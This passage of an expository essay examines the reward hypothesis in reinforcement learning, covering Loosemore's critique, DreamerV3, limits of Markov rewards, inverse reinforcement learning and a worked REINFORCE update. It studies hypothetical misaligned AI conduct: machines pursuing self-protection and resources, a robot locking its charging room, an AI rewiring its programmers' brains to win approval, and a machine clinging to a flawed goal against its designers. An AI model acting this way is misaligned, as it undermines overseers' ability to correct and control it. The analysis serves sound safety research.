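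Loosemore answered that his critics had just described the extra machinery. If the machinery has thousands of parts that together can handle the real world, he asked, why should the final choice depend on maximising one number? He also claimed that, in practice, "RL stops working when the other stuff becomes clever", and researchers then abandon the reward signal.

His answer is good as a point about explanation. If any successful method counts as reinforcement learning, then calling something a reinforcement learner identifies its task, as calling someone a chess player does, but not how it thinks. The label doesn't explain how the student came to think of L'Hôpital's rule.

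The reward can still have a large influence on what an agent does when nearly all of the agent's knowledge is in the machinery. The model-based delivery robot described earlier may have thousands of facts in its floor plan and only one number as the reward for delivering a parcel. If a programmer changes that number from +10 to −10, the robot uses the same floor plan and the same planner to avoid the recipient.

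Loosemore also argued that a small reinforcement circuit does not pass its properties on to the mind that contains it, just as a binary computer can run programs that deal in ordinary numbers. This is fair for small circuits. But a system such as AlphaZero uses the results of games to adjust the parameters of the network that evaluates positions. Reward trains the machinery in that case, so it would be odd to call the machinery a rival explanation to reward.

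### The forecasts

Loosemore's factual claim is easier to test because he attached forecasts to it. He wrote that reinforcement learning needs only an Arduino, a cheap hobbyist's circuit board, to balance a stick, but a PC to control a model helicopter and tens of thousands of processor cores to play Go or Atari games. He predicted that an artificial rat able to get by in the real world would need more than all the processing power on the planet. Learning to cook a meal would take "all the computing power in the local galactic cluster", and a system would have to turn every molecule in the universe into a computer to become as clever as Winnie-the-Pooh.

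The examples are jokes, but he is serious in claiming that the resources required grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He gives no calculation, but a simple one shows when he would be right. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with four possible actions at each step, and the agent gets a reward only if all 20 are correct. There are 4²⁰ possible sequences, about a trillion, and another ten steps would multiply that by about a million. An agent that guesses blindly has almost no chance. If the designer adds a reward after every fifth step, an agent that remembers what worked has to search only four stages of 1,024 sequences each, or 4,096 in all. A model that lets the agent reject bad actions without trying them would reduce the number further. The number of attempts grows exponentially for blind search, but for the other methods its growth depends on how much structure the task has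 and how well they use it.

The best single test is probably DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025). With the same settings for every task, it outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks. Their earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), describes it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch. This is hard because the player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground, in a landscape that is different every time.

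DreamerV3 has three main parts. A world model compresses what the agent sees into an internal state and learns to predict the next state and the reward that follow an action. A second network estimates how much future reward to expect from each state. A third chooses actions, and it practises on sequences of events that the world model generates, so most of its practice takes place outside the game. The agent trained without recordings of human play, and each run needed only one graphics processor.

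Reward trained the networks that estimate values and choose actions. The world model learned mostly by reconstructing the images it received, which gave it something to learn from at every step, even without reward. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the images from shaping the model's internal state, performance fell far more than when they stopped the rewards from doing so. The designers also helped by adding rewards along the way. Minecraft has no score for diamonds, so they gave the agent +1 for each of twelve milestones, such as the first wooden pickaxe, using the same method as the reward after every fifth step.

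So Loosemore was wrong that reinforcement learning stops working when the rest of the system becomes clever. DreamerV3 works better than its predecessors because its world model is better, and it still chooses its actions to maximise reward. But he was right that the machinery would account for most of the system's ability. As in Tolman's account of learning, the agent learns the layout of its world from what it sees, and reward determines where it goes.

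Its successor, Dreamer 4, relies on reward even less. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report that it learned to get diamonds purely from recorded data, without playing the game during training. The world model was trained first, and learned mostly from videos. The agent then learned to imitate human players, and reinforcement learning inside the world model improved its choices only after that. During the tests, a sequence of prompts also led the agent through the intermediate tasks, so it didn't have to work out for itself that it needed an iron pickaxe.

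Robots have made similar progress. In 2022, a group that included Hafner used an earlier version of Dreamer to train a four-legged robot without a simulator. In about an hour, it learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. The reward was a carefully designed sum of terms for standing upright and moving forward. The robot does much less than a rat, which also has to find food and avoid cats, but its training took far less than all the processing power on the planet.

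In 2024, a Stanford robot called Mobile ALOHA sautéed a shrimp. It had learned without any reward, by imitating people who steered its arms through the task. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported on robots that made espresso. They learned first from human demonstrations and then from reward and human corrections, which more than doubled their output on some of the hardest tasks. Neither system learned from reward alone, so neither strictly refutes the forecast about cooking. Nobody has much reason to test that forecast, since learning from demonstrations takes far less computing power.

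Loosemore wrote in the comments that reinforcement learning becomes infeasible "in pure form", so perhaps his forecasts can be defended as applying only to that form. They would then have little bearing on dangerous AI, because neither language models nor the agents that Silver and Sutton propose learn from reward alone. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts Silver and Sutton's view that powerful AI may have more in common with MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model, than with today's language models. It disputes only their confidence that such agents would be easy to control.

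### Settling among weak constraints

Loosemore had described an alternative two years before the essay, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The paper criticises a design he calls Canonical Logical AI, rather than reinforcement learning. Such a machine stores its knowledge and goals as statements built from symbols with clear meanings. It breaks its goals into subgoals and picks the actions with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much it prefers each outcome.

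He calls his proposal swarm relaxation. The basic units need not stand for anything, and each may have complicated machinery inside it. Many weak constraints connect the units. Each unit keeps changing its state to satisfy as many of its constraints as it can at the same time, until the whole system settles. He proposes that both thinking and choosing what to do work this way.

Suppose the delivery robot is halfway to room 12 with a low battery. One unit stands for carrying on and another for recharging, and each suppresses the other. The low battery supports recharging with a strength of 3. The urgent parcel and the short distance each support carrying on with a strength of 2, so the robot carries on, by 4 to 3. If it then notices that the lift is out of order, which supports recharging with a strength of 2, recharging wins by 5 to 4 and the robot turns back. It does this without a specific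 rule linking broken lifts to recharging. A realistic system would have thousands of constraints, and an error in one would rarely change the outcome. Loosemore therefore expects such a machine to be stable, whereas one badly written goal statement can ruin a logical machine.

The idea has respectable precedents in the neural network research of the 1980s, which Loosemore cites. That research also shows that the contrast with maximisation is less sharp than it seems. In 1982, the physicist John Hopfield proved that a simple network of this kind, with symmetrical connections and units that update one at a time, always settles, and that no update ever raises a quantity he called the energy. An observer could therefore say that the network minimises energy, although no part of it calculates the energy. The energy measures how well the units' present states fit together and is unrelated to future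 reward. Loosemore's units are more complicated than Hopfield's, so the proof may not cover them.

As evidence that swarm relaxation can produce general intelligence, Loosemore cites about seven billion examples, all of them people, and says the logical design has none. One commenter objected that human brains share a single evolutionary origin and so amount to one example, and that it isn't clear they fit his description better than they fit the description of agents pursuing goals. In the longer version for LessWrong, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore concedes that nobody has built a complete system of this type. He also gives no learning rule to explain how the constraints would get their strengths. Modern neural networks partly fit his description, since their knowledge is spread over many interacting numbers, and engineers often set those numbers using reward.

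### One added goal

Loosemore's disagreement with the AI safety literature goes back to Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro argued that machines with very different final goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. These are called instrumental goals. In a passage he added to the 2016 essay, Loosemore writes that Omohundro forgot to include a top-level goal that limits how far instrumental goals may override the others. With that goal included, he writes, "At a stroke, every problem he describes in the paper disappears". The LessWrong version of the 2014 paper has a similar remedy, making efficiency a goal that always ranks below the rest.

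The first commenter on the essay replied that "power" and "instrumental goal" are abstractions that nobody knows how to program. For example, it is unclear whether a chess program told to limit its power may use its queen or take pieces. This is a strong reply, because a planner does not keep its instrumental goals on a separate list. The delivery robot charges its battery because a charged robot delivers more parcels, and it might lock the charging room for the same reason. The designer has to find a rule that allows the first and forbids the second. Ranking efficiency low would not help if locking the room made deliveries more certain as well as faster. The same commenter added that other people could build AIs without the extra goal, or with a faulty version of it. A reader of Loosemore's earlier paper made the related point that designers can guard against any particular failure, but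 there will be many they don't foresee.

Omohundro had allowed for a remedy of this kind. The sentence that Loosemore quotes against him, about machines that behave like sociopaths in their pursuit of resources, begins with "Without explicit goals to the contrary". They disagree about how hard it is to write those contrary goals. Loosemore asserts that it is almost trivial, but he doesn't write one.

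Loosemore does better against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI that checks its plans with its programmers might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check before acting would do the rewiring before it checked. The answer depends on how the designer writes the instruction. Rewiring could serve an instruction to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, but a machine that may do nothing without prior approval would need approval for the rewiring too. The designer must still define approval in a way the machine can't get round.

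The paper's central argument is that a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can fail. If its programmers told it that putting everyone on a dopamine drip was a mistake, it could not ignore them and remain consistent. A commenter answered with a machine programmed to maximise benevolence as defined by some formula, B001. The machine may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its reasoning contains no error to correct, and replacing B001 would not be a good way to maximise B001. The agent that ran past the coin in the experiment by Langosco and colleagues is a small example of competence combined with the wrong goal. However, that agent did not know what its designers wanted, so it can't show what a machine that did know would do.

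Loosemore says that when people press him on such cases, they always fall back on reinforcement learning, because then no programmer writes the goals and nobody can add the missing one. He names two researchers who did this in conversation with him. One sceptical commenter checked the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research agenda and every index entry for reinforcement learning in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and found it mentioned only as one possible ingredient of an AI. Another commenter argued that the danger does not depend on the design. For example, a machine run by a parliament of subagents could fill the parliament with new members who were delighted by the plan to add more members. On this view, the task is to find the mental machinery that keeps any such system from gaming its own preferences. Loosemore replied that if people described the problem that way,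 he and they were "all pulling in the same direction".

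## Which goals a reward function can express, and what behaviour reveals about reward

To train an agent by reward, a designer has to write the goal as a reward function. Sutton's reward hypothesis implies that every goal can be written this way, but whether that is true depends heavily on what the reward function may take into account. Most research uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation, the agent's action, and sometimes the situation that follows. The agent's earlier actions affect a Markov reward only if the situation includes a record of them.

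### A goal with no Markov reward

Suppose the delivery robot passes two junctions on every trip and can turn left or right at each. Both turns at the first junction lead to the second, so the robot's choices never affect where it goes next. The designer doesn't mind which way the robot turns, as long as it turns the same way both times. Of the four possible policies, LL (left, then left) and RR are good, and LR and RL are bad.

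Write r₁(L) for the reward for turning left at the first junction, and so on. The return V of each policy is the sum of two rewards:

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = [r_1(L) + r_2(L)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(R)]$$
$$V(LR) + V(RL) = [r_1(L) + r_2(R)] + [r_1(R) + r_2(L)]$$

V(LL) + V(RR) and V(LR) + V(RL) add up the same four rewards, so they are equal. If both good policies had higher returns than both bad ones, the first sum would be larger than the second. So no Markov reward expresses this goal. For example, a reward of +1 for each left turn gives LL a return of 2, RR a return of 0, and both bad policies a return of 1. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both rewards at the second junction by the same factor.

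The designer can solve the problem by letting the robot remember its previous turn. The second junction then counts as two situations, one after a left turn and one after a right turn. A reward of +1 for repeating the previous turn gives both good policies a return of 1 and both bad ones a return of 0. This reward is still Markov, because the situation now includes the previous turn, which is the only fact about the past that matters.

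In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are goals no Markov reward function can express, whether the designer states the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths an agent might take. One example is the goal that an agent on a grid keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Some tasks remain inexpressible even if the designer can also choose the discount. Abel and Ho later summarised the theorem as if it applied to every finite environment, which is too strong, because if an agent is always in the same situation, the designer can make any set of its actions the best ones by rewarding those with 1 and the rest with 0.

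Whether a reward function can express a goal also depends on how strict the designer is. Suppose only RR is bad. If LL, LR and RL all have the same return, RR must have it too, by the equation above, so the designer can't make the three good policies exactly equal and RR worse. But a designer who only needs all three to beat RR can reward each left turn with +1, which gives LL, LR, RL and RR returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0.

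Abel and colleagues tested how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time, mostly in environments with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward function that could express them, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. The junction example would lead one to expect this, because if two very different policies are both good, a Markov reward tends to make mixtures of them good as well.

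They also found an efficient algorithm for telling whether a task has a Markov reward. For each relevant policy, it computes how often the agent will be in each situation, which turns the policy's return into a weighted sum of unknown rewards. It then looks for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good, and better than any policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It either finds such rewards or shows that there are none.

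In a further test, an agent had to cross a small grid with a fire in it, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. An agent trained on a reward designed by the algorithm soon learned an acceptable policy. An agent trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned a slightly different one. The comparison isn't quite fair as a test of learning, because someone had already worked out what the agent should do and built it into the designed reward. But it shows that a natural-looking reward can slightly miss the intended task.

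The algorithm works only if the environment is known. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without any single reward function working in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward function, even if the task is expressible in each one.

### The five axioms

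Bowling and colleagues start from preferences over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. They think defining a goal as a list of acceptable policies leaves too little for intelligence to do, since the agent would only have to carry out one of them. A preference over histories specifies what should happen, so the agent still has to work out how to achieve it.

Their Markov Reward Theorem covers preferences between prospects, which are histories or gambles over histories. It establishes that a suitable Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

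- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B doesn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
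- Temporal gamma-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the first four famous in the 1940s. Together, they guarantee a utility function, which assigns a number to each history so that the better prospect always has the higher average. Temporal gamma-indifference makes it possible to build the utility of a history one step at a time. If t is a step and h is the history that follows it, then

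$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here r is the Markov reward and γ is the discount, which may vary from step to step. The axiom can refer to the "strength" of a preference because strength can be measured using gambles. If A improves on B by as much as C improves on D, then a coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as a coin toss between B and C.

The junction example breaks this axiom. Under temporal gamma-indifference, an earlier step can weaken or erase a preference between two later steps, but it can't reverse it. The designer wants the robot to turn left again after a left turn and right again after a right turn, so the first turn reverses the preference for the second.

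An agent with a complete memory doesn't need the axiom. Its reward for each step can be the change in the utility of its whole history so far. If the utility goes from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 7, the rewards are 2, −1 and 6, which add up to the final utility of 7. So any goal that satisfies the other four axioms has a reward function. But the reward may depend on the whole history, and an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Learning from such a reward would also be hard, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and the agent would rarely see the same one twice.

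Under the theorem, whether the reward hypothesis holds depends on the goal, so the dispute should be about which axioms a goal breaks. A goal that breaks only temporal gamma-indifference is a practical problem, which the designer can often solve by adding the right fact to the description of the situation, as with the robot's last turn. A goal that breaks any of the other axioms is a more serious counterexample, because no amount of memory makes it equivalent to maximising expected reward.

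### Values that resist comparison

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues question completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice are comparable. They also ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Being unable to compare the two is different from finding them equally good. Someone who found them exactly equal would choose the breakfast if it came with a free coffee, but someone who can't compare them may still prefer neither.

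One reply is that an agent has to act anyway. A robot that can't compare two corridors will still go down one of them, so the designer might as well decide in advance which. This is reasonable advice for building robots, but it puts a ranking in the reward function that the designer never had. Adding that ranking doesn't show that the designer's own values were complete.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness also fails for living things. They say evolution doesn't optimise any fixed objective, and fills different niches with organisms that can't be ranked on a single scale, such as grass and grasshoppers. That may be a good description of evolution, but it is weak evidence about an individual animal's goals. A grasshopper could have a complete ranking of meals and dangers even if grasshoppers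 and grass can't be ranked against each other.

### Attitudes to risk

The economist Maurice Allais published a well-known counterexample to independence in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. This pair of preferences violates independence, because the second choice is the same as the first with an 89 per cent chance of one million removed from both options.

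Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence by distinguishing goals from the behaviour that results from pursuing them. A person whose choices break the axioms may have goals that satisfy them but pursue those goals badly. That could well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test on people, because any choice that breaks the axioms can count as a mistake.

A more ordinary kind of caution satisfies independence, but no Markov reward can express it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of an agent that prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model such caution by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The guaranteed 5 is then worth √5, about 2.24, and the gamble is worth half of √11, about 1.66.

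Now suppose the agent has already collected 100. Playing safe is worth √105, about 10.25, and the gamble is worth the average of √111 and √100, about 10.27, so the agent should gamble. The right choice depends on the total so far, and a Markov reward can't depend on that total.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this, provided that the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable paths in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant. So no Markov reward can turn a return into its square root, or into any other standard cautious utility. The designer can again get around this by adding memory, including the running total in the situation and rewarding each step by the increase in the total's square root.

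### Several objectives

Many people suspect that a single number can't represent a goal with several parts. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this suspicion with a self-driving taxi, which should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient.

Skalse and Abate consider a designer who has a separate reward for each objective and a rule for ranking policies by their returns on all of them. They show that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, such as three times a taxi's safety score plus its punctuality score. This excludes many rules that people find natural, such as judging the taxi by its worst score, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, or putting safety strictly first and using punctuality only to break ties. The strict ordering also violates continuity, because no gain in punctuality, however likely, would be worth any loss of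 safety. Few designers can want that literally, because the taxi would be safest if it never drove.

Constraints are a better test because people do impose them. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that should gather food while keeping its risk of death within a limit. Suppose a squirrel can forage in a meadow, where it finds 10 nuts a day at a 4 per cent risk of being eaten, or in a wood, where it finds 4 nuts a day at no risk. If its average daily risk must not exceed 2 per cent, the best policy is to toss a coin each day to choose where to forage, which yields an average of 7 nuts a day at exactly 2 per cent risk.

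No single reward function makes the coin toss the uniquely best policy, because its expected reward is the average of the two options' rewards. If one place has a higher reward than the other, the squirrel should always choose it. Subtracting 1.5 nuts for each percentage point of risk makes the meadow worth 10 − 6 = 4, the same as the wood. But then every policy is equally good, including going to the meadow every day and exceeding the risk budget.

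The squirrel also violates independence. It prefers the wood to the meadow because the meadow exceeds its budget. But when each option is mixed half and half with the wood, its preference reverses, because half meadow and half wood is within the budget and yields more nuts than the wood alone.

Hamidi and Deacon concede that having several drives isn't enough to defeat the reward hypothesis. A fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number, and if their importance varies with circumstances, the description of the situation can include those circumstances. They think the hypothesis fails when drives act as limits to respect rather than quantities to maximise. They are right about limits on average risk, but it is less clear that animals have such limits. A squirrel that collects no more reward once it is dead will also avoid dangerous meadows, and a single reward function can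 describe it.

Critics of *Reward is enough* who favour several separate rewards also argue that an agent maximising a single number is too likely to act unsafely or unethically. Keeping the rewards separate can make a bad trade-off easier to see, but the agent still needs a rule for acting when they conflict. If that rule is a weighted sum, the agent behaves as it would with a single reward, so any improvement must come from a different rule.

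These results are about what a designer can state with a standard reward function. Reinforcement learning can still address such goals with other methods. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and risk, and they outline a policy gradient method for any rule that varies smoothly with the separate returns.

### What the agent could have done

Other goals concern what is possible. A designer may want the delivery robot to always be able to return to its charger, whether or not it goes there. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary.

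A designer who knows the building can easily write a reward that discourages a robot from entering places it can't get back from, by listing those places and subtracting points for entering one. In another building the list would be wrong, and Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward function expresses a modal task in every environment. This is a limitation because much of the purpose of reinforcement learning is to let an agent work in places its designer hasn't mapped. It also matters for safety, because an instruction to avoid rooms where an accident could easily happen may be more robust to errors in a simulator than an instruction to avoid accidents.

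### Other languages for goals

Abel and Ho propose treating reward functions as one of several languages for expressing goals. Different reward functions can express the same goal, just as different sentences can have the same meaning. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho compare eleven goal languages by what each can express and how easy it is to compute with.

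Markov reward makes computation easier because an agent can work out values one step at a time, a method called dynamic programming. Abel and Ho list average reward, constraints and some risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward but still suitable for dynamic programming. They also list goals written as short computer programs that produce rewards. These programs can describe events over time and combine simple goals into complex ones.

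Temporal logic is a language for statements about order and time, such as "fetch the parcel, then deliver it, and never enter the laboratory". Engineers often turn such a statement into a reward machine, a small diagram of numbered states joined by arrows, where each arrow has an event and a reward. The delivery robot's machine would start in state 0 and move to state 1 when the robot reaches the post room. Arriving at room 12 would earn +10 in state 1 and nothing in state 0.

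The robot treats the reward machine's state as part of its situation, so ordinary learning algorithms still work. Remembering the last turn at the junctions amounted to a simple reward machine. The method works for any pattern that a fixed number of states can track. It can't handle a goal such as "over your lifetime, turn left exactly as often as right", because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

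A goal language should also make it possible to combine goals, which is harder to do with behaviours. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that sometimes wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and at other times the big cheese and a small pink one. The two small cheeses lie on opposite sides of the direct path to the big one. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, so it misses both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals before planning a new route.

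### Reading a reward off behaviour

Psychologists, economists and some AI researchers work backwards from what a person or machine does to try to infer what it wants. In AI this is called inverse reinforcement learning. It is appealing because a machine that could learn people's rewards by watching them would spare designers from writing those rewards down.

Every behaviour is optimal for some reward. If the reward is always zero, no behaviour earns more than any other, so all of them are optimal. A reward of 1 for doing exactly what the agent does, and 0 for anything else, also makes its behaviour the best possible. So the claim that a system maximises some reward, without specifying which, is compatible with anything the system might do.

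Researchers usually deal with this by assuming that people choose the best action most of the time and otherwise make random errors. But human errors are often systematic. If someone underestimates how long the journey to work takes every morning, a program that makes this assumption may infer that the person enjoys being late.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without the assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

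A man who eats a slice of cake every afternoon may like cake and act sensibly. He may instead hate cake and have a perverse planner, which always picks the option he likes least. Or he may not care about anything and have a planner that makes him eat cake regardless. All three explanations fit everything he does. Asking him wouldn't help, because his answer is more behaviour, and a perverse planner would produce the wrong answer too.

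Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless, such as whether cake is worth 1 or 10 when it is the only thing at stake, and some disappears if the observer watches a rational agent in enough different environments. More observation doesn't solve the cake problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Any reward function is still compatible with that behaviour, given a suitable planner, and a machine that acted on the wrong one could do great harm.

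Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out strange ones, even though a man who likes cake seems simpler than one who hates it and always acts against his own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. In a correct explanation, running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The strange explanations are hardly longer than that description. Given a full description of what the man does, a line or two of code turns it into "he is rewarded for doing exactly this" or "he does this whatever the reward", so both are close to the simplest explanation possible.

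The true explanation is probably longer, because it would have to specify people's untidy biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if an observer found the true explanation, reversing both the reward and the planner would give another of almost the same length with the opposite values, so the observer couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

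Only part of this has been proved. The results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the true explanation could be a single symbol. AIXI has the same problem with its reference machine. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, supported by informal evidence such as the long history of failed attempts to infer people's values from their behaviour.

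People nevertheless read each other's wishes fairly well, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that machines will need such assumptions too. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. But people disagreed about which answers were rational when psychologists asked them about Allais's choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

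This weakens the reply that people who break the axioms have orderly goals but pursue them badly, because separating their goals from their mistakes requires prior assumptions about which choices are mistakes.

### When the description predicts something

A reward can still be a useful description if it is short and predicts a lot. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this into a test. A device responds to its inputs by fixed rules, while an agent acts to achieve a goal. Every physical system can be described either way, so they ask which description makes the observed behaviour more probable.

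They take some of their examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "start heating when it is cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, used without search, only reacts to the position on the board. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves rather well.

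In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent description, the triangle's goal is one of the four balloons, and it usually takes one of the best steps towards that goal. Under the device description, a table gives the triangle's action for each combination of what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are about 100 trillion such tables. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between agent and device, and average over all the goals for the agent and all the tables for the device.

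When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was over 200 million times as probable under the device description. An inefficient path could still favour the agent description. The triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet its path was nearly 100,000 times as probable under the agent description, because the balloon was so hard to reach by following fixed reactions.

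Orseau and colleagues tested a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description was more probable than the agent description until they allowed the goal to change occasionally, which made the agent description far more probable. So a finding that something isn't an agent may only mean that the observer didn't consider the goal it had. The test also allows only two descriptions. Triangles that moved at random were classed as devices with 92 per cent probability, although neither description predicted their movement well.

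The test also deals with the constant reward. A constant reward makes all four directions equally good for the triangle at each step, so the description predicts each with a probability of one quarter. No behaviour can refute that description, but it scores worse than any description that predicts better. The test doesn't solve the cake problem, because it assumes that agents mostly act in favour of their goals, which is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer has to supply.

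*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of the degree to which an agent pursues a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function. For each level of success the agent could reach, the method finds the most random policy that does that well on average, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond how well it does. The agent's score depends on how accurately the best of these policies predicts its actions. If a robot takes the door to the charger nine times out of ten, a policy that takes it with 90 per cent probability predicts the robot much better than a coin toss. If the utility function is constant, every policy does equally well, so the most random one picks actions uniformly and predicts the agent no better than chance.

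The measure doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. The levels of success it covers include very low ones, so a policy that is excellent at getting cake also counts as a policy that is terrible at avoiding it. The man who eats cake every day gets the same score for liking cake as for hating it. His score shows that cake is relevant to what he does, but not whether he is trying to get it or avoid it.

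*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies at random, the first of which tends to produce more goal-directed policies. For instance, the first might draw a reward function at random and compute its best policy, while the second draws each action at random. A policy counts as goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to come from the first procedure than from the second. This measure can distinguish between policies even though every policy is optimal for some reward function, because some are optimal for many more reward functions than others.

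### What general competence requires

These measures describe behaviour and don't require any particular machinery inside the agent. But *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do. The proof works by recovering that model from the agent's choices.

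Suppose the delivery robot's lift comes only some of the time when called, and an observer wants to know how often the robot expects it to come. The observer lets the robot choose between having the lift come at most 60 times in 100 calls and having it come more than 60 times in 100 calls. The robot's first move must show which goal it has chosen. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. The observer then repeats the offer with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches at around 70, it is acting as if the lift comes about 70 per cent of the time. The model recovered this way becomes more accurate as the robot handles longer goals and fails less often.

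The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that only looks one step ahead, or to one that has learned a single task. A robot that has only ever delivered to room 12 can do so by habit. An agent needs a model when it has to achieve a variety of goals. The theorem also doesn't specify what form the model takes. It could be a separate component, like DreamerV3's world model, or it could be spread across the parameters of a network that its designers would call model-free.

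This supports part of Loosemore's case, since an agent that can pursue many goals needs knowledge that none of the goals contains. It also supports Silver and colleagues, who expected success in a rich environment to require such knowledge. But an agent could use the same model to pursue opposite goals, as with the robot's floor plan.

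## What reward does to a neural network, and what the network then pursues

If an agent can use the same model of the world to pursue opposite goals, something other than that model must determine which goal it pursues. The obvious candidate is the reward its engineers used in training. Many warnings about advanced AI assume this and expect a trained system to want reward itself. The way reward changes a network gives some reason to doubt that it will, though recent experiments on language models have made the idea more plausible.

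### A single update

Suppose the delivery robot's network gives each turning at a junction a score, $x_L$ for left and $x_R$ for right. The robot picks a turning at random, and the scores set the odds:

$$p_L = \frac{e^{x_L}}{e^{x_L} + e^{x_R}}$$

Equal scores give each turning a probability of 0.50. If turning left earns $R_L$ and turning right earns $R_R$, the robot's expected reward is $J = p_L R_L + p_R R_R$. To increase J, a policy-gradient algorithm needs its gradient, the list of slopes that shows how J changes with each parameter of the network:

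$$\nabla J = R_L \nabla p_L + R_R \nabla p_R = p_L\,(R_L \nabla \log p_L) + p_R\,(R_R \nabla \log p_R)$$

The two expressions are equal because the slope of log p is the slope of p divided by p. The second is an average over the robot's own choices, so the algorithm can estimate it by letting the robot choose. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the turning the robot took, then moves the parameters by that amount times a step size. The calculation doesn't use any information about why the turning earned the reward or what the other turning would have earned.

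Say the step size is 1, both scores start at 0, and the robot happens to turn left and earns a reward of 1. The slope of log p for the left turn is 0.5 with respect to the left score and −0.5 with respect to the right score, so the left score rises to 0.5 and the right score falls to −0.5. The probability of turning left is now 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

A reward of 2 would have raised the probability to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. If the robot turns left again and earns another reward of 1, the probability rises only to 0.82, because the slope shrinks as the action becomes more likely.

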